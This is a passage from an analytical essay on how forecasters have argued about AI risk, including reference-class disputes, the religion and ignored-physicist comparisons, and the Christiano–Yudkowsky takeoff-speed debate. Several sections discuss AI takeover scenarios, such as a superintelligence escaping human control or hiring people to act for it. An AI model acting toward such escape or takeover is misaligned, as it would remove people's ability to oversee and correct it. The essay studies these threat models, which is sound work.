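The next day, in *Underconstrained Abstractions*, Yudkowsky argued that a concept can pass Hanson's test and still be of little use for predicting the future, because the same data often fit several concepts equally well.

He took his example from growth economics. In one theory people get new ideas by combining old ones, say three at a time. With *N* ideas, the number of possible combinations is

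*N*! / (3! × (*N* − 3)!)

A hundred ideas yield 161,700 combinations of three, and a thousand yield about 166 million. People can't explore them all, so progress depends on how many people are looking. This may fit the economic record well, but the record supports only the claim that there are more ideas than people to exploit them. The fit would be just as good if people combined ideas in pairs or found them in some quite different way. If machines make research so cheap that explorers are no longer scarce, these details start to matter, and nobody has tested them.

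Moore's law has the same problem. You can read it as relating computing power to time, to investment, or to researchers' thinking. For decades, all three increased along with computing power, so the historical record doesn't show which reading is right. But the readings give different forecasts if researchers start thinking a hundred times faster. On the first reading, computing power would still grow at the same rate per year, which Yudkowsky found plainly silly.

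Hanson asked whether this meant that growth economics was useless as a source of concepts, or that Yudkowsky's concepts were just as good. It's a fair question, because doubts about a well-tested theory do nothing to confirm an untested one. Hanson also pointed out that he had only asked for people to vet concepts, which is a lower standard than verifying them.

### How many new assumptions are too many?

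Yudkowsky then asked Hanson to apply the standard to a hypothetical case in which the computers of 1970 could already run a researcher as good as a human. He asked whether Moore's law would have continued at the same pace, and which well-vetted concept Hanson would use to answer.

Hanson pointed to his own 1998 paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which adapts one of the simplest growth models, in which people become more productive with practice. He called the paper an early and crude attempt, but the right sort of approach. Yudkowsky complained that its machine workers became cheaper and more numerous but never thought faster than people. He didn't think speed and numbers were interchangeable. Ten thousand researchers working for one year can't do what a hundred researchers do in a hundred years, because later work has to build on earlier results.

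Hanson answered that the simplest models conventionally use one quantity for everything about labour, including the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. He then agreed that researchers could reasonably treat speed separately. Years later, commenting on a draft of the 2013 paper, he said that leaving a factor out of a model didn't mean he thought it negligible, and that model-builders usually have to leave out something important. Yudkowsky accepted the general point, but thought that leaving out faster, larger and better-designed minds would make the forecast too low every time.

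He also asked Hanson how many new assumptions you can add to a standard model before it becomes a new and unvetted one. In *True Sources of Disagreement*, posted on 8 December, he conceded that unvetted abstractions do fail. But he thought his model of researchers who run on their own chips added less to what people already knew than Hanson's did, and he suspected Hanson was really objecting to his model's conclusion.

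Hanson told another reader that there was no clear line. He said a concept can be more or less vetted, a new case can be nearer to or further from the cases it was vetted on, and confidence should depend on both. This is sensible advice, but two people can follow it and still disagree about how far a self-improving AI is from the economies that economists have studied. They need a measure of similarity to settle that, and they started arguing about abstractions because they lacked one.

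Yudkowsky had no firm rule to offer instead. His weak inside view applies when the reasons are lopsided, and people who disagree about AI will also disagree about whether they are. He wondered how such reasoning had done when it conflicted with a simple trend, but he couldn't think of a historical case. Hanson later said he was pretty sceptical of the method but would defer to more systematic data. Ideally, this would be a dated list of topics showing what each style of analysis had suggested and who had turned out to be right. He added that this meant using an outside view to decide which view to trust.

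## Classifying the people: doomsday believers or ignored physicists (2014–2017)

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about which past events resemble advanced AI. You can also ask which past forecasters resemble the people who worry about it. In 2010, taw had partly done this with his class of beliefs in the coming of a new world. This approach appeals because a reader who can't judge an argument about self-improving software can still notice that prophets of doom have a terrible record. But anyone who dislikes that class can propose another, such as scientists whose ideas the experts of their day dismissed.

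Both classes got more attention after Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that machines much smarter than people could escape our control and destroy us. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were voicing similar fears in the news. In November 2014, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected in *The Myth Of AI*, published on the website Edge, that technical people who had rejected traditional religion were re-creating it. Lanier (2014) likened the moment when machines overtake us to the end of days, and the superintelligent machine to a god that runs the world and keeps everyone in terrified awe.

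Lanier also had an argument that didn't depend on religion. He thought that if cheap printed drones started killing people, it would make little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI controlled them, because society would have to stop the drones in any case. That is sensible for drones, but it assumes we know which devices to guard, whereas Bostrom was worried about a machine clever enough to find a way to do harm that nobody had thought of.

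### Visitors in robes

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a fuller case in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016, published as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). He asked his audience to imagine people in funny robes at the front door. They believe a UFO will visit Earth in two years and want help preparing humanity. You question them for an hour and come away completely convinced. But they wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so all your experience suggests they are a cult.

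Cegłowski called the hour of questions the inside view and the judgement about the robes the outside view. This stretches Kahneman's term, since Seymour Fox took an outside view of the textbook project by recalling how many similar teams had failed. Cegłowski judged the believers by how they looked and didn't count past cases, though his listeners could add that UFO cults have been wrong every time so far. Judging people who worry about AI the same way makes sense only if they share the features of cults that are associated with being wrong.

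He also had to explain why anyone should distrust an argument they can't refute. For this he used *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. When he was young, Alexander read books of pseudohistory, such as Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, and found them obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and after them the rebuttals to the rebuttals. This cycle ended when he read several other cranks, who were just as convincing but contradicted one another. Noah's flood, for example, can't be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should believe the professors.

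This follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule. If you find false theories convincing as often as true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and being convinced should not change your odds that a theory is true. If you find true theories convincing 90 percent of the time and false ones 30 percent, being convinced should triple the odds.

Cegłowski left out two limits that Alexander had put on the idea. Alexander trusts his own reason in most cases, except when he faces notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is also glad that some people never become helpless in this way, because only they can discover that something supposedly unquestionable is wrong. He doesn't seem to have counted AI among the subjects to be helpless about. In *Book Review* (2020), he treated Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety was worth writing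 books about. His remedy of trusting the professors also gave no clear answer in 2016, because professors of AI disagreed.

### A religion for programmers

Much of Cegłowski's "outside argument" is about what the belief does to people who hold it. If trillions of future lives depend on AI, malaria and poverty look unimportant, and engineers in a rich industry have an excuse to ignore both. People who expect a machine to take over the world may decide that they had better take it over first. Under the heading "Religion 2.0", he pointed out that the imagined AI has all the attributes of God, that its believers say everyone must act now, and that they need money. He counted four ways a superintelligence might make you immortal, including restoring you from a backup if the world turns out to be a computer simulation.

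The complaints about behaviour have little bearing on whether AI is dangerous. If astronomers found a comet heading for Earth, they might also become self-important, neglect other causes and ask for money. Cegłowski said fairly openly that he was describing harm to his industry, which could be real even if the forecast were true.

The religious parallel matters more to the forecast. People like stories of doom and salvation, so these stories can spread without good evidence, and the number of believers does less to support them. That is a reason to ask for better evidence, but you can't use it to work out how far to lower the probability once somebody offers some.

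Before making the outside argument, which relied on appearances, Cegłowski gave eleven arguments on the substance. One was that a superior mind might not be able to control us, just as Stephen Hawking could not talk an unwilling cat into a carrier. Another was that you can't become the best neurosurgeon ever by repeatedly operating on the part of your brain that is good at neurosurgery, and an AI may be as interconnected as a brain. He also argued that we can't even build a secure webcam, so we are unlikely to write flawless values into a machine if we only get one chance.

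The webcam argument is a good objection to one proposed remedy, but it should alarm anyone who still expects the machine to be built. The brain surgery argument has weakened since 2016, because AI systems now do much of the research that improves AI.

He had opened the talk with the question of whether an atomic explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Before the first test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos analysed the reaction itself and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski thought they could be confident because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas our understanding of the mind is about where alchemy was in the seventeenth century. If that is right, it is a better objection than the one about robes, because it concerns the evidence and doesn't depend on what the believers look like. But our ignorance would also make it hard to be confident that advanced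 AI will be safe.

### Rutherford's moonshine

Two years earlier, Russell, co-author of the leading textbook on AI, had used the history of nuclear physics to support the other side in a reply to Lanier and others on Edge. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, a leading authority on radioactivity, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day, while crossing a road in London, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons.

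The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested that centuries could pass between such dismissals and the breakthrough. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, answered that the gap can sometimes be hours. He used Szilard only to show that an authority's claim that something is impossible is weak evidence, and added that the example didn't prove AI would end the world. He thought a convincing argument that disaster was a real possibility was enough to justify concern, and he complained that other contributors were answering the weak arguments and ignoring the strong ones.

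The story mostly holds up, and Russell took the date of Szilard's idea from the historian Richard Rhodes. But according to *The Times*, Rutherford was discussing a particular method, bombarding atoms with protons, which he correctly called a very poor way of producing energy. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford privately took atomic energy more seriously and advised a senior British official to keep an eye on it.

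"Hours" also covers only the time until Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction. He didn't yet know of any element that would sustain one. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, Szilard detected the neutrons he needed in March 1939, and the first reactor ran in December 1942. That is nine years in total, which is still quick for something an eminent physicist had called moonshine.

### Was Szilard ignored?

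The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. People there and elsewhere had cited Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead and reduced the risk. MIRI asked the researcher Katja Grace to check whether this was true, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her 72-page case study.

Grace found that Szilard's forecasts were very good. He thought that a chain reaction was possible, that it could make a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that such bombs could matter in the conflict with Germany. He was less successful at acting on these forecasts. In 1934 he secretly patented the chain reaction. Historians aren't sure whether he wanted to hide the idea or to interest the military, but the patent did neither. When Grace asked Alex Wellerstein, who studies nuclear secrecy, how a patent was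 supposed to help, he began his answer with the habits of Szilard's generation of physicists (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*). Szilard also persuaded colleagues to hold back sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris declined and published.

His best-known success was the letter to President Roosevelt that Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. Physics World credits it with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee on uranium, but Grace found that this didn't appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

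"Ignored physicist" is therefore a poor description of Szilard after 1939. Five months after he saw the neutrons, Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt for him. Szilard had found little support before that, but he didn't wish that everyone had listened sooner. According to Physics World, he was later glad that he hadn't begun his search for the chain reaction in Britain, because Germany might then have built the bomb first.

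The case supports the claim that one well-informed person can be years ahead of the authorities, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that an early warning helps. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), who wrote a history of the bomb for people thinking about AI, suggests reading that history as an account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land. Readers can learn from it about dangers they hadn't considered, but they can't use it as a map, because the same technology might have developed quite differently a second time.

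### Fermi and the Wright brothers

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky used such cases slightly differently, choosing people who went on to build the technology themselves. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argued that if even these men couldn't foresee their own breakthroughs, we shouldn't be reassured when leading researchers feel that powerful AI is decades off.

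Both stories rest on recollection. Wilbur Wright told his in a 1908 speech, as a joke about how badly he predicted things. Fermi's remark comes from Szilard's reminiscences, which Rhodes quotes. Fermi called the chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if we may die of it. Nobody had yet measured whether splitting uranium releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, and Fermi soon set out to do so.

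It isn't clear that Fermi made a mistake. Things people give a ten percent chance should happen about one time in ten. To find out whether he was too sceptical, you would need to know how his other ten percent forecasts turned out.

Experts have also been wrong in the other direction. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Yudkowsky's examples show that people building a technology can badly misjudge how far away it is, but someone who chose Simon as the example would conclude that experts expect things too early. Rabi's answer avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on Fermi having been wrong. A one in ten chance of catastrophe is worth acting on even if nothing happens in the other nine cases.

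### MIRI's reply to Cegłowski

MIRI answered the talk point by point in January 2017, in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. It agreed that looking cranky should count against an idea, but only until you have heard the argument. Suppose two odd-looking people each make a strange prediction, one about UFOs landing in Greenland and the other about AI. If you listen to both and find that only the second has good reasons, their looks should no longer matter much. People usually say that the argument "screens off" the appearance.

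MIRI preferred arguments about substance because a useful objection should be easier to make against false claims than against true ones. It gave the example of two clowns, one who claims that 2 + 2 = 4 and another who claims that 2 + 2 = 5. You can point out that the speaker is a clown equally well in both cases, but you can show that the claim implies 0 = 1 only in the second.

All this assumes that the listener can tell a good argument from a bad one, and Alexander and Cegłowski had both said that on some subjects they could not. Cegłowski used to listen to late-night radio shows about the paranormal while driving home through the forest in Vermont, and would arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. A person like that is probably right to give weight to the robes. Someone who can check the steps of Bostrom's argument has less reason to, so the two sides were partly giving advice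 to different people.

MIRI had its own examples of outsiders who turned out to be right. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. If the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, someone taking the outside view would have dismissed him along with everyone else who made such claims. MIRI thought a method that misses every "first" is acceptable when experiments are cheap but fatal when they are expensive.

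But we know about Borlaug because his wheat worked. A foundation that received a thousand letters promising to save a billion lives would go bankrupt if it funded them all. It would have to read the letters, as MIRI recommended, and appearances would help it decide quickly which to read first.

MIRI also thought the appearances were pretty good. It named ten AI researchers as examples, including Russell, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. *Superintelligence FAQ* has a similar list that mixes Legg and Russell with Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates. The AI researchers are the better evidence, since Hawking's fame came from physics. Either list is a fair answer to the charge that only a fringe group believes this.

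Neither list includes the experts who disagreed. In 2019, IEEE Spectrum ran an extract from Russell's book under the headline *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Alexander half-jokingly fell back on the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says it is impossible. Rutherford fits the rule, but it would also let you ignore every expert on one side.

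MIRI had some good answers on the substance. An AI that needed its cat in a carrier could hire someone online to do it, and people are much easier to persuade than cats. Cegłowski had also argued that an AI might need a long childhood to learn about the world. MIRI replied that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years handles 100,000 visits, roughly as many as Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. Software trained on one year of the service's records would have the equivalent of about fifty thousand years of practice. On the webcam, MIRI largely agreed with him. It said that nobody should plan on getting everything right the first time, and that its research was about machines with limited goals and error-tolerant designs.

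The reply ends with five cruxes, or claims that would change MIRI's mind if they turned out to be false. One is that an AI can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent. Another is that self-improvement could lead to doubling times closer to weeks than to years. People can look for evidence on claims like these, which they can't do with another comparison to cults or ignored physicists.

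### What a fair count would need

Both classes consist of cases selected by their outcome. People remember doomsday cults because the world didn't end and Szilard because the bomb worked, so a list of either kind will confirm whatever its author set out to show.

Suppose that someone had collected 1,000 dramatic warnings about new technology and checked them all. The numbers here are invented.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
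|---|---|---|---|
| All warnings | 10 | 990 | 1.0% |
| Experts dismissed the warning | 8 | 900 | 0.9% |
| The believers resembled a cult | 2 | 400 | 0.5% |
| Several leading researchers agreed | 5 | 45 | 10% |

In this example, a warning that experts dismissed is slightly less likely than average to be right. Experts dismissed eight of the ten correct warnings, and an essay about those eight would be very persuasive, but they dismissed an even larger share of the false ones. A warning from people who resemble a cult is half as likely as average to be right. Working that out requires knowing how many correct warnings came from such people, which a list of failed cults doesn't show. With real figures, either feature might matter much more or not at all.

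Neither Cegłowski nor Yudkowsky counted cases systematically, so their examples can show that both kinds of people exist, but not how common they are. A researcher who wanted to count them would have to decide what qualifies as a warning before looking at outcomes, and collect warnings from documents written at the time, including forgotten ones. Someone who didn't know how each case ended should judge whether the believers looked like a cult. Warnings that people heeded need separate treatment, because a prevented disaster looks the same in the record as a false alarm. Warnings of human extinction can only be recorded as wrong, because nobody would survive to record a correct one.

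### Yudkowsky's own forecasts

Looking at a forecaster's own record avoids the argument about which group the forecaster belongs to. The researcher Ben Garfinkel did this in June 2022 for Yudkowsky, who had begun to write as though AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had spent a lot of time on the subject.

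Garfinkel gave six examples. Two were forecasts that had clearly failed. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive no later than 2010. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel called the others more disputable. They included Yudkowsky's 2008 picture of a few programmers in a basement who set off an intelligence explosion with very little computing power. Garfinkel thought that the importance of huge amounts of data and computing since then had counted against this. (He noted that Hanson had a bad pick too, having praised Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand that went nowhere.)

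Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked and said a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He also thought the danger from AI deserved extremely serious attention, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from it this century in the low to middle single digits of percent.

One commenter compared the 1999 forecast to a bad school essay. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made it, described the 2001 date as only a guess, and had long since disowned everything he wrote before 2002. The commenter was confident of finding something worse in the youth of any other leading figure in the movement. Garfinkel wasn't persuaded. He argued that few people that age decide a technology is about to kill everyone and then help found an institute to prevent it, and that the old forecast was strikingly like the new one.

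Another commenter, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, thought the method was wrong. He said that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that people with spotless records have mostly avoided saying anything bold. He agreed that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, and advised taking his ideas very seriously but discounting his probabilities. Garfinkel replied that an original thinker isn't necessarily a reliable source of probabilities, and that people deciding how to divide money between AI and other dangers need the probabilities.

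Garfinkel seems right about that, but such people couldn't get the number they would need from his examples. In the formula for adjusting a base rate, *r* measures how well someone's past guesses matched what happened. To estimate it for Yudkowsky, you would have to list all his forecasts before checking any of them. Garfinkel later said he had used the first examples that came to mind, and conceded that he should have said so and that his main conclusion needed more support. He still thought the examples suggested a bias towards drama and overconfidence. They do, though a critic could compile a similar list for most people who have published forecasts for twenty years.

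### The religion comparison in 2025 and 2026

Critics have continued to compare AI risk to religion. In his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, the science writer Adam Becker describes Silicon Valley's hopes and fears for the future as an ideology of technological salvation. In June 2026, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended Cegłowski's talk, repeating its cat example, the phrase "nerd Apocalypse" and the charge that AI risk is string theory for programmers.

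Boing Boing added no new evidence. It quoted Cegłowski as calling the subject "completely inaccessible to experiment" but left out the words that followed in 2016, "given our current technology". The omission matters because researchers can now run experiments on AI systems that help to build their successors, so that part of his complaint no longer holds.

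## Choosing the scale: long trends or single inventions (2021)

In 2021 Yudkowsky debated Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had become the best-known defender of gradual takeoff. They agreed on most of the history of technology but looked at it on different scales. Christiano saw steady curves in whole industries over decades, while Yudkowsky saw particular machines that did nothing useful for years and then suddenly worked.

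The historical record contains both long trends and single inventions. Suppose an economy has 1,000 industries of equal size and one of them doubles its output in a year. The whole economy grows by only 0.1 percent because of it. So you can infer very little from a smooth total about whether its parts jump. To forecast AI from such a record, you first have to decide whether AI will behave like the total or like one of the parts.

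### The slightly worse version

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will have a slightly worse AI before anyone has an incredibly intelligent one. He expected the slightly worse AI to transform the world, so the incredibly intelligent one would arrive when the world was already changing very fast.

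The argument relies on competition. Christiano reasoned that if a company could raise some sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, somebody could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and made huge profits for six months. He later described two tendencies behind this. Giant jumps are surprising when many people are making slow, steady progress on a problem, and many people usually work on a problem that is worth a lot of money.

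As a test, he also predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. The world economy grows at about 3 percent a year, so it doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19 percent a year. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

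"Slow" is a rather misleading word for what the test allows. In the example from *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and its output triples every year. If we hold human output at 100, the years up to the first one-year doubling look like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
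| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles between year 1 and year 5, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this takeoff narrowly counts as slow. Yet the economy grows by 7 percent in year 3, a rate many countries have reached without AI, and three years later it doubles in one year.

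### The pile that was nearly critical

The chat log of Yudkowsky and Christiano begins in September 2021, with Yudkowsky typing objections to *Takeoff speeds* as he read it. He accepted that a slightly worse version of an invention usually comes first, but he doubted that it comes much earlier or does much. For example, the almost-critical version of the first nuclear reactor existed about an hour before the reactor went critical in Chicago.

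Reactor physics shows how a small difference can matter so much. Let *k* be the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. After *n* generations, the number of neutrons is

*N*ₙ = *N*₀ × *k*ⁿ

After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons would dwindle to about 45 if each produced an average of 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, but grow to about 22 billion if each produced 1.001. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement could have a similar threshold. If each improvement an AI made led to slightly less than one further improvement, its progress would die out, while a marginally better AI would improve faster and faster.

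This shows that a slightly worse version can be nearly useless, but it doesn't show that AI research has such a threshold, or how long AI systems would take to get from just below it to just above it. If *k* rose gradually over several years, people would see the chain reactions lasting longer before they died out.

Yudkowsky also expected no warning signs in the economy. He said that a self-driving car that can handle 99 percent of road situations is worth almost nothing, and that laws that stop people from building houses will stop AIs too. He thought world output would keep growing at about 5 percent a year until an AI no longer needed anyone's permission, and then everybody would die. Smooth growth until then is therefore consistent with his view, and only a rapid doubling of output while people are still alive would count against it.

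Yudkowsky thought the choice of cases in *Takeoff speeds* had decided its conclusion. In his summary, the essay excluded every jump from "the right reference class" and included competitive manufacturing without an argument. When Christiano asked for examples of the pattern that people who expect a fast takeoff had in mind, Yudkowsky listed humans and chimpanzees, fission weapons, the Wright brothers and several AI systems. He also asked where to find the earlier company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10 percent of Amazon's value. Amazon is a weaker example than the reactor. A shop that is only slightly better can take most of a market because of how customers choose, which is little evidence about whether a technology suddenly starts to work.

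### Apes, elephants and birds

Yudkowsky relied most on the step from apes to humans. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of our "brain tech" but far less than 10 percent of our effect on the world.

*Takeoff speeds* had already argued that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to build power stations, and that a quality can change abruptly when it isn't being selected for. AI developers will be trying to make AI useful at every step, so its usefulness should rise more evenly. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He agreed that the conditions are different, but said that this doesn't show the result will be smooth. Evolution changed fairly few genes and produced a creature that could master hundreds of new subjects, he argued, so a small change in design can evidently have that effect.

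In a later conversation, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, tried to work out what had changed between apes and humans. Cotra asked how much Yudkowsky's view depended on the change being something other than brain size. He said that intelligence would look less scary to him if human brains were mostly scaled-up ape brains.

Christiano guessed that brain size was the main difference between chimpanzees and humans. Brains had been growing unusually fast in primates and birds long before humans appeared, and chimpanzees are already far cleverer than most animals. Yudkowsky replied that elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours, and that large dinosaurs could have supported big brains more easily than we can. If size were enough, evolution should have favored bigger brains much earlier, so he thought our ancestors must first have acquired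 better mental algorithms. Christiano answered that elephants need big brains to run big bodies, and Cotra pointed out that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between nerve cells, than humans do.

Even the favourite example of a jump therefore depends on where you start the graph. Humans seem to appear suddenly if you start with chimpanzees, but if you start with the first primates, they are the latest point on a curve that had long been bending upwards. Cotra asked twice for a calculation of how quickly humans should have evolved if brain size explained most of it, and Yudkowsky didn't have one ready.

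The same conversation narrowed the disagreement about AI. Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to improve itself to superintelligence in two years will exist before one able to do so in two hours. Christiano expected the second to come several years after the first, with the time needed perhaps halving each year. Yudkowsky saw no reason to assume that the gap would be longer than two years. He suspected that AIs below some threshold would never reach superintelligence however long they ran, and that the first AI above it might get there quickly.

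### How far ahead was AlphaGo?

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Yudkowsky had long treated this as a break in a trend. Christiano thought people overestimated the jump, and he tried to measure it.

Go players measure differences in strength in handicap stones. Programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. DeepMind estimated that the first version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, and faster hardware accounted for one of those stones. This gain was close to the earlier trend. AlphaGo's successors then gained about eight more stones, and Christiano estimated that the whole series was five or six years ahead of the trend.

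Yudkowsky wondered whether somebody had chosen stones afterwards because they made the past look predictable. The obvious measure, he said, was Elo, the rating system used in chess. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that he was using a stone to mean a fixed number of Elo points anyway. But he redid the sum:

- The old trend was about 200 Elo points a year.
- The strongest DeepMind program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at the old rate.
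- It had taken about five years, so it was about 11 years early.

After subtracting for extra hardware and for a flaw in how DeepMind estimated the ratings, he reached a best guess of about ten years, which he acknowledged was a lot more than five.

Within a few hours, a careful person had doubled his estimate of the jump using the same published results. He still didn't count the jump as evidence against his view, because very few people had been trying to build a good Go program. Yudkowsky's lesson was that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it contained little that was new compared with earlier AI.

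Chess might have made a better test, because neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky could have picked it for its outcome, which is rare in these debates. Many people had worked on computer chess for decades, and Christiano asked Yudkowsky to predict whether the arrival of neural networks would show up as a jump in a graph of chess engines' performance. Yudkowsky expected a small jump at Deep Blue, a levelling off, and another jump with DeepMind's programs, but said he had no strong opinion and didn't remember anyone reporting a break in the trend. Christiano found a list of results by year, but it ended just as neural networks came in, and he didn't know how large their effect would be either. They then went back to discussing Go.

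### Bombs and aeroplanes

Christiano then described the disagreement as one about reference classes, in which he compared AI to early computers, aeroplanes, cars, trains, solar panels and almost everything else, while Yudkowsky compared it to nuclear weapons. He guessed that Yudkowsky saw it differently and thought ordinary technologies were jumpy too. He asked for an example, other than nuclear weapons, of a technology whose impact was that discontinuous.

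Yudkowsky gave the Wright brothers' aeroplane as an example. Christiano replied that the first aeroplane had to get much better before it mattered, that aviation turned into an industry as it improved, and that hardly anybody had worked on flight beforehand because the early machines were worth so little. The two men drew opposite lessons from the same event. The first powered flight took place on 17 December 1903, but it would not be visible on a graph of world transport.

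They called this the difference between "innovation" and "industry". Yudkowsky thought of AI as an invention that somebody gets to work. Christiano replied that inventions start small and become more like industries before they have large effects, and that AI was already well into this change. The surprising prototypes had appeared years earlier, and companies were now raising billions of dollars to make them bigger.

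Christiano thought that even the atomic bomb didn't quite qualify, though he conceded that it was more extreme than almost anything else. The Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, and he thought that a few more years and tens of billions more would have made the bomb a significant but not absurd improvement in destruction per dollar. He also thought it was no accident that the country that built the bomb accounted for about 35 percent of the world's spending on munitions.

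Yudkowsky sarcastically invited Christiano to dismiss the bomb altogether. Perhaps, he said, it hadn't changed the outcome of the war, and surely nuclear weapons looked like business as usual on some graph. He suggested plotting destruction against the whole industry's spending instead of per bomb. This is a fair complaint about Christiano's method, because almost any jump will shrink if you can choose what goes on the vertical axis. But it applies equally to people who want to find jumps, and a general would sensibly care about the cost of destruction.

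Yudkowsky then made the search for precedents look less important by saying that he expected disaster because he expected AI to be different. If AI were just like coal or nuclear weapons, he said, he wouldn't be more worried about it than about those. Christiano was happy with that answer and only wished that it came with a prediction about how AI would look different some time before the end.

### Counting the jumps

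Katja Grace's group AI Impacts tried to settle this by collecting technological trends and counting the large jumps. By 2020 it had examined 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest structure, the size of ships, and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. For each one, the researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate a new record represented. They counted a jump as large if it represented more than 100 years of progress.

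They found ten events that clearly produced a jump of more than a century's worth of progress on at least one measure. These included the first nuclear weapons, the enormous steamship *Great Eastern* and the transatlantic telegraph. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. About a third of the trends contained at least one of the large jumps, but on average these jumps accounted for only about 14 percent of a trend's total progress.

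The 14 percent figure fits Christiano's claim that most progress doesn't come from jumps, though Yudkowsky can point out that jumps worth a century of progress do happen. The figures probably overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts chose its trends partly by looking for events that seemed likely to be discontinuous.

The study is more helpful on the argument about the bomb. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight. AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar, though its evidence on cost was weak. So both men were roughly right about their own graphs. To apply the result to AI, you would still have to know which measure of AI is like energy per unit of weight and which is like energy per dollar.

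### Two hours of Atari

In November 2021 Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. In his logged discussion with Paul Christiano, he said this result, if true, looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". He thought learning from little experience was central to the path towards advanced AI, and DeepMind had put a lot of effort into MuZero, the program EfficientZero improved on.

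It took some time to establish how big the improvement was. The EfficientZero paper reported scores 170 to 180 percent better than the previous best. Rohin Shah of DeepMind pointed out that this meant scores 2.7 or 2.8 times as high. Yudkowsky thought scores were meaningless here and wanted to know how many more frames an older program would need to perform as well. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed about four times as many.

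Christiano found that unremarkable. By his rough estimate, programs had become four times as efficient one year, twice as efficient the next, and now four times again. The record on this task had belonged to a small academic group, never to MuZero, and EfficientZero mostly combined that group's way of predicting the game with MuZero's way of searching ahead. Few people had bothered to work on the task. EfficientZero's success would have surprised Christiano more if DeepMind had already made a serious attempt and failed, because he would then have given a new project of similar size only a 10 to 20 percent chance of success.

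Yudkowsky's best argument in the exchange was his reply that if a big jump is allowed because nobody worked hard on the problem for two years, the work that leads to advanced AI might be neglected in the same way. He asked whether Christiano was assuming that this work would be mainstream. Christiano said that he was, roughly. He expected any line of research close to transforming the world to attract far more work than language models did in 2021, and he was willing to bet against surprises from elsewhere.

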